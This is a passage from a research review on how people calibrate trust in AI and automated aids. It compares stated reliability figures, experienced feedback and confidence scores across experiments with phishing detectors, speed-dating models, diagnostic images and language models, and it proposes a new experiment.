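In the ship experiments, Hutchinson and colleagues found that students accepted the aid's advice more when they rated its reliability above their own, much as Gao and Lee's equations imply. But a period of low reliability made estimates and acceptance diverge. Trust ratings may differ from both. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, one group used an aid that improved and another used one that got worse, and neither the group nor the stage of the experiment detectably affected how much people said they trusted the aid.

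### Memory, and differences between people

The previous section's leading explanation for neglected errors was that people choose based on a few remembered outcomes. Strickland and colleagues tested three models based on this idea, and overall the models did worse than the two-speed rule. The model closest to the pattern-matching account of Erev's "wavy" reactions, in which people recall what happened after similar runs of outcomes, did worst. It couldn't reproduce the drop in estimates after an error, because correct answers were slightly more likely than usual after an error in these experiments.

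The small-sample account of choice may still hold, because the students were estimating a probability, and people may use their memories differently when they have to act. Also, a model in which people recall many outcomes, but recent ones more readily, makes nearly the same predictions as a delta rule.

Students also differed widely in which model fitted them best. For 83% of them, one model was clearly the best fit. Among these students, the two-speed rule, which won overall, fitted best for only 17% to 48%, depending on the condition. The two-speed and single delta rules together fitted best for 26% to 61%, and the Bayesian model with equal weights for at most 9%. Some students seem to have kept their estimate fixed until the evidence against it was strong, and then changed it by a large amount.

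For other students, the best model was a constant with no learning. This was true of 47% of the clear cases in the small-drop condition, where reliability fell from 90% to 70% for 40 ships and then recovered. These students may have been unable to detect the change, or may not have tried.

The slider could have affected these results. It returned to 50% before every estimate, so students had to move it even if they hadn't changed their minds. Earlier experiments left the slider at the previous answer, and people tended to make occasional large jumps, perhaps because doing nothing was easier than making a small adjustment. Resetting the slider avoids that problem but may pull estimates towards 50%.

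Learning would probably be harder outside the laboratory. The students had only one task, and Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on their earlier opinion of it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, found that an aid's reliability affected people's performance less when aids of three different reliabilities appeared in random order than when people used one aid for a whole session. Someone who switches between several AI systems in a day faces a similar problem.

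The formulas also treat all errors alike, though people probably weigh some errors more heavily than others. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed on an "easy" task than after it failed on a "hard" one.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

*Learning to Trust* tested whether people can learn to correct for AI confidence scores that are consistently too high or too low. The 200 participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour was most common, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every condition.

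| The AI's confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high confidence meant probably wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence quickly. At first they judged 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers to be right, but by the end only 19%. The paper explains this with a delta rule that adjusts two quantities instead of one. If the AI reports confidence $c$, the person thinks it has a probability $v$ of being right, where

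$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept $b$ is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and the slope $w$ is how much attention they pay to its confidence. After each answer, both change in proportion to the difference between the outcome and $v$. When the AI reports 50% confidence, the last term is zero, so only baseline trust matters. The fitted values imply that people initially thought such an answer had about a 65% chance of being right. By the end, those with the overconfident AI thought the chance was about 13%, and those with the underconfident AI thought it was about 92%.

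People had much more trouble with reversed confidence scores. In the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that condition still judged 60% or fewer of the answers correctly, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions. These people had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that an answer was right, but they never learned to treat it as a sign that the answer was wrong.

These were close to ideal conditions for learning. An ideal observer could have told right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time from the scores alone, and people saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. A user of a system that is right 95% of the time would need about 500 answers to see that many errors, and would have to discover every error themselves. A warning would be faster, but *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that telling people about miscalibration helped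 them detect it but also made them reject so much good advice that their decisions did not improve.

### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

An AI system may be good at one kind of work and bad at another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults use a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each of 10 rounds per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

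Participants' opinion of the AI in one task affected their expectations in the next. For every 10 points higher someone's estimate was at the end of a task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues call this irrational, since the tasks were unrelated. But a real model that is better at one task may well be better at others, in which case some carryover makes sense. Part of the effect may also come from people who are optimistic about AI in general and so give high estimates in every task. The 3-point figure comes from an analysis that tries to allow for this.

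*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they are not.

Within each task, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. To calculate the Bayesian figure, Biswas and colleagues measured how firmly each person held their initial belief by asking beforehand what their estimate would be if the AI's next answer turned out right, and if it turned out wrong. Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 70% and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen 10 answers should lower their estimate by about 6 points after an error, but the typical drop would be about 3 points.

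This need not conflict with the strong reactions to the latest outcome in the ship experiments, because the benchmarks differ. A Bayesian who assumes a fixed reliability should change their estimate a lot at first and then less with each answer. The rate of 0.03 is slower than this Bayesian's until about 33 answers, counting those implied by the initial belief, and faster after that. Biswas and colleagues looked only at the first 10 answers in each task, where slow updating is easiest to find.

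The average also combines two very different responses. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67% of estimates did not change at all after feedback. Among those that did change, the average response was about 95% of the Bayesian one, compared with 49% across all estimates. The 95% figure leaves out the occasions when people should have changed their estimate and didn't, so it doesn't show that people update almost perfectly once they decide to. People were more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they expected.

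Some people may also have changed their minds slightly but not bothered to report it. But those who never changed their estimate in any of the 30 rounds finished an average of 30 points from the truth, compared with 21 for everyone else. Participants got immediate feedback on every answer, and the AI was wrong one time in ten even on its best task. Users have less to learn from when their system fails less often or when they rarely find out that it has failed.

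## Do people use a system differently when they are told its reliability and when they experience it?

People seem to use a system differently when they experience its reliability than when they are told it, though few experiments have compared the two. Seeing which outputs were right tends to change how much people act on an aid's advice, while reading a percentage sometimes changes only how much they say they trust it. But hardly any of these experiments can show whether people give rare errors the wrong weight, because either the aids failed too often or errors had no particular consequences.

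### Phishing warnings

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016) brought the description-experience gap into research on automation with *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*. They pointed out that most earlier studies had let people discover an aid's reliability by using it, although in practice someone could often just tell them. They studied phishing emails, which pose as trustworthy messages to steal sensitive information. An automated detector warns people about suspicious emails, and they decide whether to heed the warning.

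*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with easy and difficult emails. The experiments varied how reliable a phishing detector was, whether participants read a description of its reliability beforehand, and whether they got feedback. Feedback brought both behaviour and self-reported trust closer to the detector's actual reliability. Reading the description beforehand raised only self-reported trust.

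*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of an automated system for recognising military targets, also found that description affects what people say about an aid. People who were told how often the system raised false alarms said they trusted it more than people who weren't, whether the rate was low or high. The system was equally reliable overall in both cases, so equal trust may have been reasonable. Still, it's odd that learning of a high false-alarm rate raised trust. Perhaps people trust a system more when someone is open about its faults.

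Feedback doesn't always help people match their trust to a system's reliability. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports an experiment in which an aid's reliability changed during the session and people got immediate feedback on their performance. Trust fell in both groups and did not follow the changes in reliability.

People who read the odds of a gamble usually see no outcomes before they choose, but everyone in the phishing experiments used the detector. Even participants who got no feedback could compare its verdict with their own impression of the email. The phishing experiments therefore measure the effects of adding a reliability figure or feedback to ordinary use. This is closer to the situation of most AI users than the gambling experiments are, but it isn't a pure comparison of description with experience.

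### False alarms and misses

A follow-up, *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust* (Chen, Mishler and Hu, 2021), had 510 people recruited online classify 20 emails each. The phishing detector was right 60% or 90% of the time. Its errors were all false alarms (legitimate emails labelled as phishing) for some participants and all misses (phishing emails labelled as legitimate) for others.

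People agreed less often with a phishing detector that made false alarms. When the detector was right only 60% of the time and its errors were misses, they agreed with it more than they should have, though feedback reduced this. A plausible reason is that phishing emails are designed to look legitimate, so readers are already inclined to agree with the detector when it misses one.

Higher reliability and feedback both made people's classifications more accurate. A description alone did not improve accuracy, yet Chen and colleagues also list explicit description among the things that improved performance. Both can be true if a description helps only in combination with something else. For example, people told that the detector is right 90% of the time might defer to it and so classify more accurately. Chen and colleagues recommend showing both a reliability figure and feedback if the aid is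 reliable.

The follow-up measured behaviour by how often people agreed with the detector, which is not quite the same as how much they relied on it. Someone who ignores the detector and classifies 80% of emails correctly, with errors unrelated to the detector's, will agree with it 74% of the time when it is 90% reliable and 56% of the time when it is 60% reliable. They will therefore seem to adjust to its reliability.

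Feedback can exaggerate this appearance because it can also teach people to recognise phishing. *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* (Chen, Proctor and Li, 2016) defines experience in this task as feedback on people's own choices. If the person who ignores the detector improves from 80% to 90% accuracy, they will agree with the better detector 82% of the time and the worse one 58% of the time. The difference grows from 18 points to 24, although they have learned nothing about either detector. Some of the benefit of feedback in these experiments may therefore come from people getting better at reading emails rather than at matching their reliance to the detector's reliability.

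### Were the errors rare enough?

Chen and colleagues fairly described the 2018 result as extending the gap "from rare events to common events", so the explanations developed for rare events may not apply to it. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for losses, people give a stated 40% chance of an error a weight of about 39%. So if people react differently when they read that a detector is wrong 40% of the time than when they see it fail that often, overweighting of the stated probability can't be the reason.

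At 90% reliability, the formula predicts some overweighting, since a stated 10% gets a weight of about 17%. A 10% error rate also counts as rare by the usual convention. But someone who classifies 80% of emails correctly and can't tell when the detector is wrong would do best to follow it every time, at least if false alarms and misses are equally bad. Someone who ignored its rare errors would also follow it every time. So if feedback increases agreement with the 90% detector, people may have become well calibrated or may be neglecting its errors.

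An experiment can distinguish these only if neglecting rare errors leads to the wrong choice, as it does in the running example when an error takes 30 minutes to repair.

### Practice with a decision aid

In *Effect of Descriptive Information and Experience on Automation Reliance* (2011), Nirit Yuviler-Gavish and Daniel Gopher studied how much people relied on a decision aid whose recommendations were beneficial on average. Participants relied on the aid little when they had only read about it, but more after 50 simulated trials. Reliance after the trials was much the same when the researchers left out the description.

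The gambling experiments would lead us to expect this rise in reliance if following the aid brought frequent gains and rare losses. But reliance could also rise without any rare losses. Suppose that following a recommendation gives an even chance of gaining 20 points or losing 10. Many people would turn this down when it is described to them, because the loss bothers them more than the gain attracts them. After following it for 50 practice rounds, fewer than 1% of people would have lost points overall. Practice would teach them that the gains outweigh the losses in the long run, which could increase their reliance even though neither outcome is rare.

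The second finding, that the description made no difference once people had experience, fits research on gambles. *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience* (Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and Speekenbrink, 2018) reports that an accurate description adds little when a task is simple enough to learn by doing, but has more influence when the task is complex and slow to learn. Learning how often a usually reliable AI system fails is slow, so a description might be more useful there than it was with Yuviler-Gavish and Gopher's aid.

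In their experiments, experience made people rely more on the aid. This was an improvement because the aid was worth following, unlike the unchecked answers in the running example.

### Warnings that changed behaviour

Descriptions of a system's reliability do sometimes affect how people use it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease. The students judged whether each tissue image had more dark or light cells, with an AI's recommendation shown above it. The recommendation was correct for 50 of the 60 images. It was wrong for all ten images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, none of which were among the first ten images shown.

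The groups differed only in what they read about the AI at the start.

| What people read | Errors on images where the AI was wrong | Estimate of the AI's error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 27% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | 22% |

People could do this task well without help. They made errors only 5% to 7% of the time on images with 60% dark cells, which were just as hard but which the AI got right. The higher error rates in the table therefore come largely from people following bad advice. The figures did not appear to make people reject good advice, since accuracy on the other images was about the same in every group.

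The effect is less certain than the table suggests. The only reliable difference was between people who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong and people who got no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the misleading images. By then, people with no figure had begun following the wrong advice more often, while those who had read the figure stayed cautious. Underweighting would produce this kind of drift in people who had started with at least ten correct recommendations, but habit or boredom might also explain it.

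The people who were given no figure came closest to estimating the AI's true error rate of 17%, yet they followed its bad advice the most. Like Barron and Yechiam's students, they didn't act in line with their own estimates. The figures seem to have affected behaviour in some way other than by making people's estimates more accurate.

A vaguer warning also helped. In a second experiment with 198 people, half read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. They misclassified about 17% of the misleading images, compared with about 30% for those who read only that AI can reduce human error. Whether the AI's errors were false positives or false negatives made no reliable difference, unlike in the phishing follow-up. In a third experiment, people who had read such a warning still made more errors with the AI's help than people who worked alone.

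Two things might explain why a description changed behaviour here but not in the 2018 phishing experiments. Anyone who looked carefully at the tissue may have been able to see the right answer, so the warning only had to get people to look. Looking carefully doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to recognise a phishing email. Alternatively, the figures may have corrected too high an opinion of the AI, as happened in the lie-detection task in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. People there who hadn't seen an accuracy figure overestimated the two less accurate versions of the AI, and those with higher expectations were more likely to switch to its guess.

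### Language models with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how feedback affects reliance on language models. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a model for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth it argued against whatever the participant had said.

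This avoids the problem with agreement rates, because people who adopted the model's answer in the last conversation had to give up their own. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation, while 128 students in the second did not.

| The model's record in the first four conversations | Adopted its answer in the fifth, with feedback | Adopted its answer in the fifth, without feedback |
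|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Every participant had read that "The advisor may not always be correct" and that they should think critically, a warning much like the disclaimer under a chatbot's text box. Students who got no feedback still believed a model that had been wrong four times out of four. They rated the consistently wrong model as making more errors than the consistently right one, so they seem to have noticed something, but they were just as likely to follow the wrong model as the right one.

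In these experiments, the student had been unsure about the fifth question, which partly explains why the model was so persuasive. A third experiment, with 420 students, instead used the question each student had most confidently answered correctly, and randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. On this question, the model always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, it persuaded 67% of students if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 21% if it had been wrong in all of them. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

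The 67% figure is the most relevant to a reliable system. A model that is right 95% of the time has an 81% chance of being right in four conversations in a row, so most of its users would first see four correct conversations, as these students did. When the model then made its first error, students who had received feedback on its successes were more likely to accept the error than students who hadn't (67% compared with 38%), even though they had been about 95% sure of the right answer. Feedback protects people from a system that is often wrong, but it can make them more likely to accept an occasional error from a system that is usually right.

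This doesn't necessarily mean that the students underweighted rare errors. It's reasonable to take a model seriously after four correct answers out of four, and Jones and colleagues didn't give the students an accuracy figure to compare with their experience. Four conversations are also too few to show what people do once they have seen a system fail at its true rate.

### A test with rare errors

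As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tested whether people who rely on a language model give its rare errors more weight when they read the error rate than when they experience it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes an experiment with 577 people in which a generative AI made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its diagrams. The experiment varied only the error rate and the difficulty of the task, not what people read about the system.

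Other recent work applies the gap to the choices language models make, rather than to the people who use them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares how 20 models choose between gambles when given either stated probabilities or a history of outcomes, and *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) examines how models learn from repeated choices.

A direct test could turn the running example into a task for money. An AI answers 200 questions and is wrong about 5% of them. For each answer, participants either pay 1 cent to check it or accept it, and accepting a wrong answer costs them 30 cents. There would be three groups:

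- One reads the error rate and both costs, but sees no results until the end.
- One reads nothing about the error rate or the cost of an error, but sees after each decision what accepting and checking would each have cost.
- One gets both the figures and the results.

The questions should cover topics participants know nothing about. Otherwise they will use their own knowledge to decide which answers to check, as Jones and colleagues' students did when they held on to answers they felt sure of. The AI should make exactly five errors in each set of 100 answers, at random points, and the researchers should compare how often people check during the second 100. By then everyone who sees results will have seen errors at the true rate, so any remaining difference can't be due to too small a sample.

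The experiment also needs a version in which accepting answers is better than checking them. With only one cost level, a group that checks often might be overweighting errors or might have worked out that checking saves money. Reducing the cost of an error from 30 cents to 15 makes accepting the better choice, because it then loses an average of 0.75 cents per answer.

| | An error costs 30 cents | An error costs 15 cents |
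|---|---|---|
| Better policy | Check | Accept |
| Prediction if people overweight errors they read about | Check | Check |
| Prediction if people underweight errors they experience | Accept | Accept |

The choice of 15 cents matters because at 10 cents prospect theory would predict that people who read the figures would also accept the answers, and this version would no longer separate the two groups. At 15 cents, accepting counts as a loss of about 1.2 and checking as a loss of 1, given the 11% weight that the theory gives to a stated 5% and Tversky and Kahneman's adjustment for the size of losses.

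If people are well calibrated, they will check in the 30-cent version and accept in the 15-cent one. If the description-experience gap carries over to AI, the group that only reads the figures will check too much in the 15-cent version, where errors cost less, and the group that only sees results will check too little in the 30-cent version. The group that gets both is the most like real users, and its behaviour would show whether the figures still affect people's choices once they have experience.

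Another group could face the same costs and probabilities with two unmarked buttons instead of an AI. Any difference between their choices and those of the people using the AI would show how far people treat an AI's error as more than an unlucky draw. Some participants could also estimate the error rate at the end, to separate their beliefs from their choices.

If each person made only one choice, the experiment would need about 110 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 18.7 percentage points, the average for gambles against certainties. Detecting a gap of 9.7 points would take about 410 per group. With three groups at each of two cost levels, the total would be roughly 660 or 2,460 people, though averaging over 100 decisions from each person should reduce it.

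## When a stated accuracy and a user's own experience disagree, which prevails?

Experience usually prevails once people have seen a record of a system's performance, but a stated figure rarely loses all its influence. The figure matters most when people have no record to compare it with, when it is lower than the accuracy they go on to see, or when the task is slow to learn by doing. A warning also has more effect on people who read it before they start than on people who have already had a run of good results. In the main experiments with AI, though, the "experience" was itself a percentage on a screen, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to someone who sees answers turn out right or wrong one at a time.

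### How far should one error move a stated figure?

Suppose a company states that its system is right 95% of the time, and a user finds one error in the first five answers. How much the user should lower their estimate depends on where the 95% came from. If the company tested the system on 1,000 questions much like the user's, the user can add their five to the 1,000, as in the Bayesian formula for learning a fixed reliability. That makes 954 correct answers out of 1,005, or 94.9%.

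But the tests may not resemble the user's work. A system that does well on exam questions may do worse on questions about one firm's contracts. If the user thinks the company's 1,000 tests are worth only as much as ten cases of their own, the stated 95% counts as 9.5 correct answers out of ten. After one error in five uses, the total is 13.5 out of 15, so the estimate should fall to 90%.

| What the user finds | Estimate if the tests are worth 1,000 cases | Estimate if the tests are worth ten cases |
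|---|---|---|
| One error in 5 answers | 94.9% | 90.0% |
| Ten errors in 100 answers | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| No errors in 20 answers | 95.1% | 98.3% |

Both users are reasoning correctly, so favouring one's own experience over a published figure is not always a bias.

The weight a user gives the tests can greatly change when they should stop checking. In the running example, where accepting answers unchecked is worthwhile only above 96.7% reliability, a user who counts the tests as ten cases should stop checking after six correct answers in a row. One who counts them as 1,000 cases would need more than 500. If the 95% figure does hold for users' tasks, the first six answers will be correct for 74% of users. Most users who count the tests as ten cases would therefore stop checking when they should continue, only because they underestimated how relevant the tests were.

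### Speed dating with a model's help

The best-known experiments on this conflict are by Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They asked participants recruited online to predict whether a speed dater would want to see their date again. Participants read about the two people, including the dater's ratings of the date, and made a prediction. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The researchers mainly measured how often participants switched to the model's prediction when it differed from their first one.

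In the first experiment, 1,994 people each judged 40 dates. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set. All these figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that achieved them on 500 test cases. They chose 40 dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour between the groups came from the stated accuracy, not the advice.

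Over the first 20 dates, people followed the model more if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had read 60%, 70% or no figure. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation between people in how often they switched (an eta squared of 0.061). A screen then showed each participant their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. Over the next 20 dates, the stated figure accounted for only 1.4% of the variation (0.014), though it still made a detectable difference, mostly between people who had read 60% and those who had read 90% or 95%. A reminder of the stated figure appeared with every prediction, so forgetting doesn't explain the drop.

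Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct final answer, on top of a flat payment of $1.50. The bonus made no detectable difference to how often participants followed the model or to the effect of the stated accuracy.

Two further experiments varied the model's score on the first 20 dates.

| Experiment | People | Stated accuracy | Accuracy on the first 20 dates | Did the stated figure affect switching after people saw the score? |
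|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but less than before |
| 2 | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | Not detectably |
| 2 | 757 | 60% or 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at every score |

The two rows for the second experiment together cover its 757 participants. The results for a score of 55% seem to conflict, but Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between 60% and 90% was too small to produce a detectable effect, while the gap between 50% and 90% was large enough. The score itself also mattered in the third experiment. Everyone saw the same predictions for the last 20 dates, and people's switching depended on how well the model had done on the first 20, whichever stated accuracy they had read.

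### What the score told people about themselves

In the first experiment, people in every group agreed with the model more often after learning its score. This included people who had read that its accuracy was 90% or 95% and then learned that it had scored only 80%.

This is probably because the screen also showed people how badly they had done. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model. People who had read that the model was 95% accurate learned that it was less accurate than that, but nearly all of them also learned that it was more accurate than they were. Yin and colleagues looked separately at people who had scored above the model's stated accuracy of 60% or 70% but below its actual accuracy of 80%. These people also tended to follow the model more afterwards, as they would if they were comparing their own score with the model's.

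The one exception came in the second experiment, when the model had a stated accuracy of 90% but scored 55%. People who had scored below 55% themselves did not follow it significantly more afterwards. When a model falls far enough short of its stated accuracy, people may become suspicious of it even if it would still improve their answers.

The stated figure lost more influence in the first experiment than it should have by the Bayesian benchmark. If people had given each of the 500 test cases as much weight as each new case, 20 new cases with a score of 80% would have lowered an estimate of 95% to 94.4% and raised one of 60% to 60.8%. The two groups should still have held very different views of the model's accuracy. However, switching doesn't measure those views directly. Someone who is right 55% of the time does best to adopt every answer from the model, whether the model is right 60%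 or 95% of the time. The stated figure might therefore have lost influence partly because people discovered that they needed help, whatever the model's exact accuracy.

This suggests that having people attempt some of the work alone and see their score before they use the system is an easy way to improve reliance, and Yin and colleagues recommend it.

### A score is also a description

Halfway through, participants saw two percentages that someone else had calculated, but they never learned whether any particular prediction was right. So the researchers' "observed accuracy" was partly a description. It was newer than the stated accuracy and, unlike it, concerned dates that participants had just judged themselves and appeared next to their own score.

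These experiments therefore tested how people respond to two conflicting numbers, and the more recent and relevant one strongly influenced them. They don't show what happens when someone discovers errors one at a time. A person who finds four errors in 20 predictions might react strongly to the latest one, or remember only a few of the successes, whereas a score of 80% gives all 20 predictions equal weight. Chen and colleagues' phishing experiments are closer to ordinary experience, and feedback also changed behaviour more than a description did in those experiments.

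In experiments with gambles, Yechiam, Rakow and Newell found that repeatedly showing people summaries of outcomes increased their risk taking. If AI users react the same way, a running tally such as "96 of your last 100 answers were correct" might make them less careful, even though it reminds them that errors occur.

### Three numbers at once

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and added the model's confidence in each prediction. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, it predicted 55% or 95% of the first 20 dates correctly, and its confidence stayed either fairly low (50% to 80%) or high (80% to 100%). For the last 20 dates, everyone saw the same predictions, each shown with all three numbers.

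The table gives the effect of each number over those last 20 dates, as the difference between the high and low groups in standard deviations.

| | Switching to the model's answer | Belief that its predictions were correct | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the first 20 dates | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Confidence | No detectable effect | 0.56 | No detectable effect |

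The score affected switching about four times as much as the stated accuracy did. This is partly because the two scores were 40 points apart and the two stated figures only 30, but the score still had about three times the effect per point.

The model's confidence in each prediction had the largest effect on people's stated beliefs but no detectable effect on their behaviour. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people used it as a starting point when estimating the chance that a prediction was correct, because both numbers were on the same scale. In this experiment, a score based on 20 earlier predictions changed behaviour more than information about the individual prediction did. Relying more on the score could be a serious mistake when a system's confidence is well calibrated, because only the confidence helps users tell which answers to check.

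### Low figures may last longer than high ones

Stated accuracy had more influence after the model scored well than after it scored badly. Rechkemmer and Yin found that a higher stated figure made people switch to the model's answer more often only if the model had also scored well. Similarly, in the second experiment by Yin and colleagues, the difference between a stated accuracy of 60% and 90% no longer had a detectable effect after the model scored 55%, but it did after a perfect score.

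The first half of this pattern could be good reasoning, but the same reasoning doesn't explain the second half. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of getting 11 or fewer of 20 predictions right. A person who sees that score should conclude that the 90% figure doesn't apply to these dates, and should stop treating the tests behind it as worth hundreds of cases. A model that is right 60% of the time has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of getting 20 out of 20. People who saw a perfect score therefore had just as much reason to discard the 60% figure, yet those who had read it still followed the model less than those who had read 90%.

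In 2016 Barg-Walkow and Rogers reported a similar asymmetry with an automated aid. When they understated its reliability, people continued to underestimate it, but when they overstated it, people soon adjusted their opinions to match the aid's actual performance. The false figures made little difference to how much people used the aid.

The speed-dating results may simply reflect how well people did without the model. In the experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, people working alone were right about 54% of the time on the first 20 dates. A model that scores 55% is hardly worth following, whatever its stated accuracy, while people can differ widely in how much they follow a model with a perfect score. The third experiment by Yin and colleagues also counts against a simple rule, because people who had seen the model score 55% still switched to its predictions more often when its stated accuracy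 was 90% than when it was 50%.

If the asymmetry is real, a company that understates its system's reliability to be safe might leave some users doubting the system long after they have seen it do better. The company may not foresee this if it assumes that users will correct the figure as they gain experience.

### Stated figures with no record to compete with

When people have no record of outcomes, they have no experience to weigh against a stated accuracy, but the figure still doesn't always change what they do. The lie-detection task in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* tested such a figure under favorable conditions. The 545 participants read five transcripts from an old television game show and tried to identify which of three contestants was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guesses for the same transcripts. Some of them also read how many of those five guesses were right, though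 not which ones. The figure described the cases they were judging, so its relevance was clear.

| The AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy not stated | Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy stated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

The last row shows no reliable difference, and 60% was roughly what people had expected. Stating the worst AI's accuracy also kept people's answers from getting worse. Without the figure, their final answers were five percentage points less accurate than their first guesses.

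Even so, people who knew that the AI had been right only one time in five switched to its guess 14% of the time, although picking a contestant at random would have been right a third of the time. People sometimes act against a stated figure even when it is accurate, relevant and uncontested.

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that stating an AI's accuracy did not make people follow it more. In the experiment, 281 people decided whether to approve ten loans, saw an AI's recommendation for each, and then decided again. Some read that the AI was 75% accurate. Others also read a comparison, such as the reliability of a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains, but the comparisons had no effect either. Following the AI more would have helped, because it was right about seven of the ten loans, while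 people's final decisions were right only 52% of the time.

The comparisons may even have done harm, since people who saw one made slightly worse decisions than those who didn't. People's experience with the thing used for comparison could also affect how they interpreted the stated accuracy. One participant wrote that weather forecasts were wrong most of the time and found it ironic that the AI was supposed to be as accurate as one.

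He and colleagues think that people ignored the figure because they overestimated their own ability. They did not measure people's estimates of their own ability, so this is a conjecture, but it fits the speed-dating results, where people followed the model more after seeing their own poor scores. The figure may also have been too close to what people already expected to affect their behavior. In the first speed-dating experiment, reading that the model was 70% accurate had about the same effect as reading nothing.

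More recent evidence is more favourable to stated figures. In *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts, and systems that combine the two. People expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. When given explicit accuracy information, however, people used advice from all three more, and they used the more accurate sources more.

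### Warnings before and after safe experience

So far the stated figure has come before the experience. With AI the order is often reversed, because a company may learn of a weakness only after people have used the system for months. The order makes no difference to a perfect Bayesian, since a warning and 50 good outcomes are the same evidence whichever comes first.

*The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) tested this with gambles. Participants chose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents, and the other paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15 instead. Half read a warning about the possible loss before they began, and half read it after 50 choices. The late warning added that the risk had been there from the start.

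In the first study, with 62 people, those who got the warning late chose the risky button more often over the last 50 choices than those who got it early, though the difference could have been due to chance. The comparison was also uneven because people saw only the result of the button they pressed. Those who had read the warning early and avoided the risky button had seen fewer of its good outcomes.

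The second study removed this problem by showing the results of both buttons after every choice. By the halfway point, everyone in the analysis had read the same warning and seen the same 50 good outcomes. Over the last 50 choices, people who had read the warning at the start took the risk 53% of the time, compared with 80% for those who had read it halfway through.

The analysis left out the few people who had seen the $15 loss, and excluding them might have distorted the comparison. In the third study, any loss took effect only at the end, so the researchers could include all 46 participants. The figures were 46% and 71%.

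Barron and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the difference. The first, the primacy effect, is that people give a warning more weight in later choices if it arrives at the start. The second, the initial history effect, comes from habit. People tend to repeat their recent choices, and those warned late had spent 50 rounds mostly pressing the risky button. Using a statistical model of the choices, the researchers estimate that primacy accounted for 70% to 90% of the difference. Habit mattered most just after the late warning and then faded quickly.

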